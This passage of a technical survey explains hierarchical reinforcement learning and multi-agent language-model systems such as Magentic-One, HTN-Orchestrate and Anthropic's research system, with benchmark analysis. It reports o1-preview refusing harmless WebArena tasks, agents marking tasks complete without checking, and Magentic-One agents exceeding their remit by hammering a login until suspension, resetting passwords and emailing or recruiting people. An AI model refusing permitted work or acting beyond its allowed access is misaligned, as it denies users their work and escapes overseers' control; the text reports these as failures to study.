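Sutton and colleagues proved that a policy that interrupts in this way has an expected return at least as high as the original policy from every state, even if the agent skips some opportunities to interrupt. Each interruption replaces the rest of an option with something of higher expected value, and later interruptions can only add to the gain. The guarantee applies to averages, so a single run may still turn out worse, and it depends on the values being right. The comparison also ignores any drawback of switching that the rewards leave out, such as a half-finished job that somebody must clean up. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* later extended interruption to tasks that never end, where performance is measured by the average reward per step.

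Remote Agent's Smart Executive did not look for a better plan while the current one was working, and the planner would have been too slow to do so. Interrupting a subtask is practical when the values of the alternatives are already stored and comparing them takes almost no time.

### Rewarding obedience

When an order turns out badly, a hierarchical learning program has to determine whether to adjust the level that gave the order or the level that carried it out. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) addresses this problem with a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers, in which each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards or punishes it. Under a rule called reward hiding, a sub-manager is rewarded for doing what its manager ordered, whether or not this helps the manager meet the order from the level above. A sub-manager that disobeys gets no reward, even if its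 disobedience serves the larger goal.

The two-door room shows why this can work. Suppose the manager orders the robot to leave by the lower door. The worker obeys in three moves and is rewarded, while the manager is penalized for the nine-move route. After enough trials, the manager learns to order the upper door instead. If the worker had been penalized for the manager's mistake, it might have learned to avoid the lower door even when ordered to use it, and the manager could no longer rely on it to follow orders. Dayan and Hinton point out that the workers don't need to understand the commands at first. They learn what each command means from the behaviour that is rewarded when it is given.

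Naming the door also removes the flaw in Exit, because the parent then chooses between two subtasks with one end state each, and Dietterich notes that local and overall optimality do not conflict in such cases. However, the manager has more orders to choose from. The rule also leaves checking orders against the goal entirely to the upper levels, since an obedient worker will carry out even an order that defeats the goal.

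Dietterich met the same problem of assigning blame when he gave the taxi a fuel tank. If the taxi runs out of fuel before delivering the passenger, it loses 20 points and the trial ends. This happens during a move, so the penalty falls on Navigate, which cannot predict it unless its tables include the fuel level. But Navigate only drives where its parent sends it, and the mistake was that Root did not send the taxi to the filling station. In Dietterich's solution, the programmer assigns the ordinary penalty for moving to the moves and the fuel penalty to Root. He left automating this assignment to future research.

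### How much faster the hierarchies learned

The early experiments used small mazes, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. Dayan and Hinton found that their feudal hierarchy explored a maze more efficiently than flat Q-learning once it had learned to carry out commands at each level. Dietterich reports that MAXQ did even better on the same task. Each level of the feudal hierarchy made choices using only its own table, whereas a parent task's estimate in MAXQ includes the values its child subtasks have learned.

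His main experiment used the fickle passenger and unreliable steering, in which each move went sideways with probability 0.2. He tuned each method's settings separately and averaged 100 training runs. With reduced tables, MAXQ-Q reached the best performance possible under call and return after about 40,000 actions. Flat Q-learning needed roughly twice as many to reach that level, but then went on to reach the true optimum. The hierarchy reached that optimum only when it re-decided at every step. Without the reduced tables, MAXQ-Q took longer to converge than flat Q-learning, so the task tree alone did not explain the speed-up.

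In a second, ten-by-ten maze with 100 possible goals, MAXQ-Q with reduced tables learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning. Re-deciding at every step shortened its routes by about one move on average, but flat Q-learning eventually found routes about one move shorter still.

The largest gain, about tenfold, came in a maze of hallways and intersections, where the tables could hardly be reduced. MAXQ-Q stored 52,043 values there, and the flat method stored fewer than 16,704. The tree contained detailed advice about following walls and backing away from obstacles, which probably explains much of the gain. The two methods also explored differently, and Dietterich chose MAXQ-Q's starting values carefully, so the tenfold figure does not measure the effect of hierarchy alone. He did not know whether the program had reached even a recursively optimal policy.

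A person supplied the tree in all three experiments. Dietterich acknowledged that this would disappoint some readers and hoped later work would automate it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, calls this research problem option discovery. An algorithm has to construct the options itself, specifying where each may start, what it does and when it stops. One approach gives each option its own reward function, which again raises the question of who chooses the right bonus. Another fixes some of the three parts in advance to reduce the search. A third gives every option a label z and uses one shared policy, π(a | s, z), so what the agent learns about one option can carry over to similar ones.

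Language models can also write a new subtask in words for each goal. Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model, learned from reward how to delegate such subtasks.

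## Magentic-One: an executive that keeps written ledgers

Dietterich's programmer had to list in advance the states in which each subtask ends. A large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues, can invent subtasks as it goes. No such list then exists, so the executive has to judge from the workers' reports whether a subtask has succeeded or is making any progress. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft Research, is the clearest published example. It describes an executive that writes down what it knows, what it plans and how the work is going, and consults these notes before every step. The system ran mainly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, so its scores are out of date, but its monitoring loop is still easy to follow because every check is a question in plain English.

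The executive, called the Orchestrator, directs four workers. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. The Orchestrator cannot operate the browser itself, and Fourney and colleagues compare the Orchestrator to someone giving technical support over the telephone. It sends WebSurfer an instruction in words. WebSurfer carries out a single action, such as a click or a search, and reports back with a screenshot and a description. Only one worker acts at a time, whereas Anthropic's later research system runs several in parallel.

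### Two loops and a counter

When a request arrives, the Orchestrator writes a task ledger listing the facts it already has, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. The guesses have their own heading so that half-remembered knowledge is not mistaken for fact, but workers may fall back on them when they are stuck or short of time. The Orchestrator then reads a description of each worker and adds a plan that assigns each step to a worker. Neither the Orchestrator nor the workers have to follow the plan exactly.

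This is the outer loop. In the inner loop, the Orchestrator answers five questions before each step and records the answers in a progress ledger:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which worker should act next?
- What instruction should that worker get?

The Orchestrator uses the first question to check whether the goal has been met, the next two to monitor the work, and the last two to assign it. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments, it kept the current plan until the counter reached three. It then left the inner loop, wrote down what might have gone wrong and what it had learned, and revised the ledger and the plan. The workers cleared their contexts (the text they had in view) before starting the new plan.

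The progress question addresses a weakness of Remote Agent, whose components kept sending "still alive" signals after the plan had stalled. But the counter can rise only when the Orchestrator asks its questions, which it can't do if a worker never reports back. The system therefore needs a time limit as well. Magentic-One lets users set one, along with a maximum number of attempts.

### A stall and a new plan

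One test question is which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. The following illustrative run uses invented shops.

The Orchestrator records the park, the distance and the price limit as known facts. It needs to look up the supermarkets and their salads, and it guesses that large chains sell salads for less than $15. It plans to have WebSurfer find the shops on an online map and then check each shop's website.

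| Step | Instruction to WebSurfer | Report | Progress? | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search a map for supermarkets near Lincoln Park | Three shops: A, B and C | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Find prepared salads on A's website | One costs $9 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Find prepared salads on B's website | The site asks for a delivery address | No | 1 |
| 4 | Open the menu for prepared food | The same request for an address | No | 2 |
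| 5 | Reload the page and open the menu again | The same request | No, and repeating | 3 |

The Orchestrator returns to the outer loop. It adds A's salad to the known facts, notes that B's website doesn't show its prices, and writes a new plan to look for B's prices on a delivery service and then check C. WebSurfer finds a salad for $11 at B and nothing under $16 at C. The Orchestrator decides that the request is satisfied, reviews the transcript and answers "A and B".

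Suppose that B is five blocks from the park. The answer is then wrong, even though the stall counter worked and every report was true, as in the conference with too small a hall. The map search returned shops near the park, but no step in either plan measured the distance. The Orchestrator could have caught the mistake by testing each shop against each condition in the question, but its check of whether the request is satisfied doesn't force it to do that.

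### The scores and what they measure

Fourney and colleagues ran the system on three benchmarks between August and October 2024. GAIA has 300 test questions that may require browsing, reading files or writing code, and each has a short answer that a program can check by matching. AssistantBench has 181 test questions that take a person several minutes of web research, and gives partial credit. WebArena has 812 tasks on synthetic websites, where a script checks the answer or the final state of the page.

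| System | GAIA (%) | AssistantBench, with partial credit (%) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o | 32.3 | 25.3 | 32.8 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | 38.0 | 27.7 | not reported |
| Best other system | 40.5 | 26.4 | 57.1 |
| People | 92.0 | no figure | 78.2 |

One version of Magentic-One used o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had optimised for logical reasoning, for the outer loop and the coding. Fourney and colleagues give no WebArena score for this version because o1-preview refused 26% of the tasks on a code-hosting site and 12% of those on a shop's administration pages, which made a fair comparison impossible. One refused task was a harmless request to create a group with named members.

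Fourney and colleagues call the results statistically competitive. On GAIA and AssistantBench, this means they found no significant difference between Magentic-One and the best rival. Each GAIA score has a margin of error of five to six points, so the comparison could easily miss a real gap of a few points. On WebArena, two systems were clearly better. The team had also debugged its set-up on about half of the WebArena tasks. Magentic-One scored 35.1% on those tasks and 30.5% on the rest. Its large lead over GPT-4 doesn't measure the value of an executive, because GPT-4 was an older model.

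Magentic-One compared better with its rivals on hard tasks than on easy ones. Fourney and colleagues suspect that planning and tracking add a fixed overhead that is worthwhile in long tasks but only creates more chances for error in short ones. Most tasks took dozens of model calls, and one could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes.

An ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its contribution, gives better evidence about the executive. The team replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose who should act next. On GAIA's 165 validation questions, performance fell by 31%. The simpler version had no ledgers, plan, progress tracking, loop detection or explicit instructions to the workers. The experiment therefore supports these features as a group but cannot show how much the stall counter contributed. Removing a single worker reduced performance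 by between 21% and 39%, even though the others sometimes compensated. When no worker could run code, for example, FileSurfer read the program and predicted its output.

For the error analysis, GPT-4o wrote a post-mortem of each run from its log, labelled it, and then merged similar labels until the list stopped changing. The most common label described agents persisting with unproductive actions, such as repeating a failed search in the same words. The stall counter is meant to stop this, but it depends on the model recognising that it is stuck, and a revised plan may lead to the same dead end. The second most common label described agents marking tasks as complete without enough checking. These labels warrant some caution because GPT-4o also did most of the work in the runs it diagnosed. One example describes two agents opening order histories simultaneously, which is hard to reconcile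 with a system that runs one worker at a time.

None of the five questions is about whether an action is permitted. During development, a wrong setting prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password, which is a reasonable new plan if progress is the only test. In a few other runs, agents went further and tried to recruit people by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors, and one drafted a freedom of information request. The attempts failed because the agents lacked the accounts or tools they needed, or because human observers stopped them. Fourney and colleagues recommended giving agents as little access as possible and having them pause for human approval before any action that is hard or impossible to undo.

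### Where teams of agents go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of seven systems, including Magentic-One. They identified 14 kinds of failure from the logs, guided by expert annotators who worked through 150 of them. Agreement between annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then helped label a collection of more than 1,600 logs.

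An earlier round of the project, with about 200 logs, gave these shares:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | An agent disobeys the task specification, repeats steps or loses the conversation history |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
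| Checking | 21.3% | The agents stop too early, or check the result incompletely or not at all |

Better briefs would not prevent all of the 42% of failures in the top category, because an agent can disobey a clear specification or repeat a step that its brief never asked it to repeat. The first version of the paper called this category "poor specification", but the later name, "system design issues", fits better. The goal check is probably more important than the 21% suggests, because every wrong answer that reached the user had passed whatever final check there was, wherever the error began.

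Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive and reviewer. It had solved only a third of their programming tasks. Clearer roles and a workflow that allowed work to return to an earlier stage improved its performance by 15.6%, but the group concluded that such simple fixes were not enough to make these systems reliable.

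Their categories also reflect the systems they studied, in which the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that each keep a private context. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but a lead agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs. In both settings, agents sometimes delegate work and then fail to integrate the result. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that monitoring without meaningful validation could make an unreliable system look trustworthy. A progress ledger would fit that description if the model answered "yes" every time without consulting any evidence.

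### HTN-Orchestrate: dispatch, wait or finish

In Magentic-One, one Orchestrator plans the whole task and directs every step. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides these jobs between two levels. A Planner maintains a task tree and records which subtasks depend on others. This is hierarchical task network planning with a language model in place of the handwritten methods. When the Planner decides not to split a subtask further, it gives that subtask its own Orchestrator, which can run up to three workers at once.

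The Planner doesn't split a subtask until the results it depends on have arrived. One test question leads from a role-playing-game supplement published in 1993, through a children's book by one of its authors, to the radio station that carried that author's father's programme. The first subtask was to find the supplement and its four authors. Once those names had arrived, the Planner wrote the next subtask, which was to find out which of the four had written the children's book. A version that planned everything in advance had to search for any children's authors with game credits, then compare them with the supplement's authors. Both versions found the right answer, but planning in advance took 20 workers instead of 15.

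At each decision point, a subtask's Orchestrator reads the reports so far and the list of work in progress, then chooses one of three actions:

- **Dispatch** more workers if the reports leave a gap, or if a proposed answer still needs an independent check.
- **Wait** if the workers already running cover the open questions.
- **Finish** if a verifier has confirmed a complete answer, or if no distinct line of inquiry is left.

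When the Orchestrator finishes a subtask, it returns it as either "resolved" or "exhausted_unresolved". Both count as completed, so dependent work can proceed with whatever evidence there is. But the Planner also receives information that the delivery robot's top layer discarded: whether the subtask achieved its aim.

If the tree cannot produce a plausible answer, the Planner may rebuild it once. It keeps findings that have a source and a supporting quotation, but doesn't use them to mark any new subtask as done. In one case, the system had to find the third song in a music blog's list of 24. The first search ran out of time without finding the post. The rebuilt tree added a search based on the blog's weekly features, and the system found the list and named the right song. A version that could not rebuild the tree named the wrong song, but it used only 18 workers, compared with 72 for the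 full system.

Deng and colleagues limit the tree to two levels below the root and four children per split. An Orchestrator gets 12 decisions per subtask, or 24 if the Planner rebuilds the tree and keeps that subtask. A subtask may take up to two hours and a question up to eight, with half an hour reserved for writing the answer. When the budget runs out, the system answers from the evidence it has and lists what it could not settle.

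The system was compared with three others that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ReAct and DeepSeek Harness each use a single agent. In Agent Team, a main agent sends out workers in parallel without an explicit task tree.

| Benchmark | Questions | ReAct | DeepSeek Harness | Agent Team | HTN-Orchestrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 1,266 | 73.9 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
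| FrontierScience-Research | 60 | 25.0 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 100 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| SUPERChem (chemistry) | 256 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| PRL-Bench (physics research) | 100 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

HTN-Orchestrate came first on all five, but some of the leads are small. On FrontierScience-Research, it beat Agent Team by only two questions, and each system had one run per question. On BrowseComp, Agent Team, which has no task tree, achieved most of the same gain over ReAct. Apodex, the company behind Agent Team, funded the study, and four of the researchers worked on it as interns there.

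The ablations used 200 BrowseComp questions. The full system answered 184 correctly. It answered 181 when it planned everything in advance, 179 when each subtask had a single worker, and 179 when the Planner could not rebuild the tree. These differences are too small to show which parts matter. For instance, the full system correctly answered nine questions that the version without rebuilding got wrong, while that version correctly answered four that the full system got wrong. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. The extra coordination also made the system slower. It averaged 58 minutes per question, compared with 28 when each subtask had one worker.

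Rebuilding the tree may be more useful as a warning that the answer could be wrong. The full system was wrong on 8 of the 35 questions where it rebuilt the tree, but on only 8 of the other 165. A person with limited time to check its answers could start with the 35 questions that led to a rebuild.

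## Anthropic's research system: when a lead agent beats a single agent

Magentic-One's Orchestrator ran one worker at a time. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, described a research system whose workers search simultaneously. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test. Such systems also use far more tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The gain could therefore come from good coordination, the extra tokens, or both.

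### From question to cited report

The system answers research questions from the web and from the user's own documents. It works in five steps:

1. The lead agent, which is the executive, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Beyond 200,000 tokens the system cuts the text short, and an unsaved plan could be lost.
2. The lead starts several workers, typically three to five, and gives each a brief.
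3. Each worker searches, judges what it has found, looks for gaps and searches again. Then it reports to the lead.
4. The lead combines the reports and decides whether it knows enough. If not, it starts more workers or changes its strategy.
5. A separate citation agent goes through the finished report and the documents, and matches claims to sources.

The model that made the plan also does the goal check in step 4. The citation step can't replace this check, because a report can cite a source for every claim and still leave half the question unanswered.

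In the version Anthropic described, the lead waits until every worker in a batch has finished. It cannot redirect a worker that has gone off course, the workers cannot communicate with each other, and one slow search delays the whole batch. Even so, running workers in parallel and letting each use several tools at once cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

### What a brief has to contain

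According to Anthropic, a lead agent's brief to a worker needs an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early lead agents wrote much shorter briefs. When a lead agent told its workers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The lead might give one of those workers a fuller brief: "Find out which kinds of chip are scarce in 2025, and why. Return a list with a cause and a source for each. Try company filings and the trade press before a general web search. Leave out 2021, because another worker is covering it." Only the lead can write that last instruction, since no worker knows what the others are doing.

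Early lead agents also misjudged how much work a question needed, and some started 50 workers for a simple one. The engineers added rules of thumb to the lead's instructions, so that its job included deciding when not to delegate. Finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may need two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten workers.

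Some faults were unrelated to the brief. Human testers noticed that the agents chose content farms, which are sites written to rank highly in search engines, over academic papers and other better sources. Bad tool descriptions also misled workers, so the engineers had an agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Later agents that used the new description needed 40% less time for their tasks. Anthropic made most of its improvements by rewriting instructions, whereas the makers of Kimi K2.5 later trained a model to delegate.

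### Better coordination or more tokens

The 90.2% figure comes from a test comparing Claude Opus 4 working alone with a team that had Opus 4 as its lead and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, as its workers. Anthropic gives the example of a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team divided the request into tasks for its workers and found the answer, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. This question is nearly ideal for branching because each company's board can be looked up separately and the results only need to be combined into a list.

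The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic does not publish the scores or the number of questions, and it does not say whether the two systems had equal budgets. In its general usage data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as a single agent.

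Anthropic's engineers found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, the web research benchmark also used to test HTN-Orchestrate. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. But the choice of model can matter more than the number of tokens, since upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice as many tokens.

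Such a correlation doesn't show that every way of using more tokens would work equally well, and a single agent can't always make good use of more. Suppose five workers each read 100,000 tokens of web pages and send the lead a 2,000-token report. The lead reads 10,000 tokens. An agent working alone would have to read all 500,000, and with a context window of 200,000 it would have to drop or summarise most of them along the way. In this case, dividing the work makes the extra tokens useful.

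The lead agent in this example never sees 98% of what its workers read, and it cannot recover a detail that a report left out. As a partial remedy, Anthropic suggests that workers save long results as files and send the lead only a reference, so that it can open the original instead of relying on a summary.

### The case against parallel workers

One day before Anthropic's post, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, advised developers against building multi-agent systems. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argues that parallel workers make decisions that nobody notices until their outputs don't fit together.

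Yan imagines an executive that must build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one worker for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first worker misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The executive then has to combine the two.

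Sending both workers the original request would help, but not enough. In real use the request usually comes out of a long conversation, and the executive may have consulted files before deciding how to split the job. Yan therefore wants agents to share their full records, not just individual messages. Even then, the two workers may choose clashing visual styles, because they work at the same time without seeing each other's work. Each action settles something the brief left open. A longer brief could specify the style, the bird's size and speed, and the width of the gaps, but whoever writes it has to think of all these beforehand.

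Yan recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, so that each decision can take the earlier ones into account. For very long jobs, he suggested having a second model compress the history into its main events and decisions, though he warned that this is hard to get right. He based his argument on reasoning and Cognition's experience, and gave no measurements.

The usual reply is that search is easier to divide among agents than writing. Two workers that read different websites don't change them, and if their reports disagree, the lead can send a worker to find out which is right. Two workers that edit the same program can each undo what the other relies on, as happened with the subgoals in the blocks problem. Anthropic made the same distinction in its own post, where it considered most coding tasks less suited to parallel work than research and its agents not yet good at coordinating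 in real time. Search also involves hidden decisions, as when one worker took "the shortage" to mean the one in 2021, but that mistake wasted only one worker's effort and left the other reports usable.

### Five arrangements on the same tasks

The two posts could both be right, because they deal with different kinds of work. A group from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT compared several kinds directly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

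- a single agent;
- three independent workers, whose answers a final step joins together without comparing them;
- a central executive that directs three workers for up to five rounds;
- three peers that debate for three rounds with no executive;
- a hybrid, with a central executive and some messages between workers.

This made 260 combinations across six benchmarks, with one model missing from two of them. The table gives averages across models. The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% in the first row means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

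| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | With a central executive | With independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
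| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

In one financial task, one worker read news and regulatory material, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. An agent working alone went through the same material one search at a time and did not get through enough of it.

PlanCraft shows the opposite. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centrally run team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, which takes a single step, and a second to check the inventory, which all of them could already see. Only the third worker did anything necessary. The team did worse because it divided the task needlessly and had to exchange messages as a result, which supports Yan's advice but not his explanation based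 on hidden decisions.

Yan's explanation applies best to programming, where the average loss was small, at 3%. Each SWE-bench task is a repair to an existing program, which often leaves little work to divide among agents, and the group used only 20 of the tasks. Each result for one model in one arrangement has a margin of error of about 20 points. The loss is compatible with his view but doesn't support it much.

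The web research result is the most relevant to Anthropic's claim. A central executive added almost nothing on average when every arrangement was meant to have the same budget, which suggests that extra tokens account for much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain. However, the tests differ. Anthropic's system does best on questions with many independent parts, and Kim and colleagues allowed an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. They also tested three newer models on the same benchmark, and all three did better with a central executive. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%.

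It is hard to confirm that the token budgets were equal. Over all six benchmarks, the single agent and the centrally run team succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the paper reports three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent. The budgets can have been equal only if they count tokens differently from that efficiency figure. If the teams used more tokens, the gain in finance is due less to coordination than it seems, and the loss on PlanCraft is even worse.

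### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times, the hybrid 5.1 times and the centrally run team 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how many more tasks a team got wrong. Independent workers failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. The centrally run team failed on 53.7%, practically the same as a single agent.

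The independent team did badly partly because its design didn't integrate the workers' results. If one worker gave a company's revenue in dollars and another in euros, the final step would print both. A central executive at least sees the reports side by side. In the group's error counts, agents lost track of something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, but in only 8.3% under a central executive. This doesn't fit Yan's argument, which predicts that dividing a task loses context. Coordination failures were rare under a central executive, at 1.8%, and most common in the hybrid, at 12.4%, where workers received messages from two directions.

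The group also offers a rule for when to use a team. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to hurt. The rule matched 94% of cases on the two benchmarks with 20 tasks each. But single agents scored almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold on both. Adding a central executive raised the score by 81% on one and lowered it by 19% on the other, so how well a task divides evidently matters more than the single agent's score.

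The statistics behind the rule are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. After the group accounted for having only six benchmarks, one result that held up was that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents, which is unsurprising. The rule depends on another result, that a high starting score reduces the benefit of adding agents, and this was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The group's formula correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but for the three newer models it wrongly predicted the hybrid every time.

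The best number of workers is also unclear. Kim and colleagues estimate that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four, but in their own trial Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent in web development were lowest at around eight agents. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, and using fewer tokens per agent doesn't mean that the result was better.

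### One writer and several advisers

Ten months after his first post, Yan revised his position. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now gets teams of agents to work, as long as only one agent writes and the others advise. For example, a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of the bugs are severe. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and it doesn't compare them with results from a single agent that has the same budget for checking its own work.

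The reviewer did best when it shared no context with the writer beforehand, although Yan's earlier principle was to share everything. Yan gives two reasons for this. A reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work out from the code what it does, and may question something the user was wrong to ask for. Models also make worse decisions as their context grows, and the reviewer starts with a short one. The writer then decides which findings to act on, because it knows what the user wanted. Yan's first principle therefore holds for workers whose output has to fit together, but not for an independent reviewer, which does better with less context.

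Cognition has also gone further than one writer. A manager Devin can split a large job among child Devins and follow their progress. Yan lists what went wrong at first:

- Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well.
- They assumed that their workers could see what they themselves could see.
- Workers didn't pass on discoveries that should have changed what other workers were doing.

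He thinks better training will help with such problems. He has less hope for swarms in which agents negotiate without a manager, and calls them "mostly a distraction".

### Teams as a product setting

By the summer of 2026, customers could run a team of agents by choosing a setting. OpenAI's ultra setting for GPT-5.6 coordinates four agents in parallel by default, using more tokens to get stronger and faster results. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a primary agent delegates the work, the others do their parts at the same time, and the primary agent combines what they return. This is broadly how Anthropic's 2025 system worked. For developers building their own version, OpenAI recommends this approach for complex tasks that divide cleanly into independent streams of work.

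AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that ultra raised GPT-5.6's score on a newer version of Terminal-Bench from 88.8% to 91.9%, using roughly four times the tokens. If those second-hand figures are right, ultra gains about three successes per 100 tasks, and each one takes as many extra tokens as nearly 100 ordinary attempts. That may be worthwhile for a fault in a bank's software, but not for most errands. The figures also show that a team can still improve on a single agent that already does well, as long as it can use more tokens.

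One way to cut the cost of a multi-agent team is to use cheaper models as workers. Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics*, from a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, cites a result from Anthropic. A team led by the expensive model Claude Fable 5, with the cheaper Sonnet 5 as workers, achieved 96% of an all-Fable 5 team's BrowseComp score at 46% of the cost. This compares two teams, so it doesn't show that either was better value than a single agent. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower cost per task. In a programming test by the software company Databricks, which Arize also cites, Sonnet 5 cost $2.09 per task while Opus 4.8 cost $1.94, despite Opus's higher price per token, because Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet also completed fewer tasks, 81% against 87%.

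Researchers haven't settled whether the better model should lead. Arize describes a test by the company Writer in which delegation worked reliably only with the two strongest of six models. Kim and colleagues found a slight advantage in using the stronger model for the workers. A team of GPT-5 workers led by the much weaker GPT-5 nano scored 21% on web research, and the reverse arrangement scored 19%. Two other pairs of models also did better with the stronger model as the workers, by five points each. With 100 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

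### When to remove a worker

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains how delegation saves space in the main agent's context window. Everything that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads during a session stays in that window, which slows its responses and adds to the cost. Someone adding a feature to a large program may need to know how an existing service handles logins, or where to find the shared function that formats dates. A worker can look this up in its own context window and return a short answer, and it needs to know almost nothing about the project to do so. Anthropic says that Claude Code automatically delegates a task that matches the description of an available worker.

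By the same reasoning, some workers aren't worth having. A separate context window saves little if the worker's brief must repeat most of what the executive knows, or if its report is nearly as long as the material it read. A worker that can't start until another has finished saves no time. In these cases the executive might as well do the job in its own loop, as the single agent did with the diorite wall.

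Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, gives developers similar advice and distinguishes four degrees of control. In the first, the executive calls a worker like any other tool and gets a result back, but can't correct the worker along the way. In the second, it can start several workers and choose when to collect their results. In the third, it can also keep workers running and send them further instructions, so it must track what information each one has. In the fourth, it can let the workers message each other directly, which requires a top model for every worker. Schmid recommends starting with the first, which he thinks is enough for most tasks that seem to need a team, and moving up only when the task requires it.

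He adds that a better model may one day do alone what takes four coordinated agents today. Kim and colleagues' results with three newer models on web research suggest the same. With the best arrangement, all three reached 48% to 50%. GPT-5.2 was the strongest of them alone, so it gained little from a team, while the two Gemini models gained about 40% in relative terms. A team that was worth using with last year's model may no longer be worth using with this year's. Running the new model alone on the same tasks, with the team's whole budget, would show whether it is.

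## Recursive language models: a program that calls itself on parts of the problem

Anthropic's lead agent writes a brief for each worker, which is manageable with ten workers, but some questions need hundreds. For example, someone with a file of 3,000 quiz questions may want to know whether more of them ask for a number or for an explanation. A reader has to judge every line, because questions like "What is a tonne?" and "What is the unemployment rate?" are worded too similarly for a keyword search to sort them. Recursion suits such jobs because a program can keep dividing the input until each part is small enough to handle directly. The older system described below divides the input by a fixed rule, while in the newer ones a language model decides where to divide it and writes the program that does so.

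### Summaries of summaries

GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in 2021, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless used models of this family to summarise entire novels.

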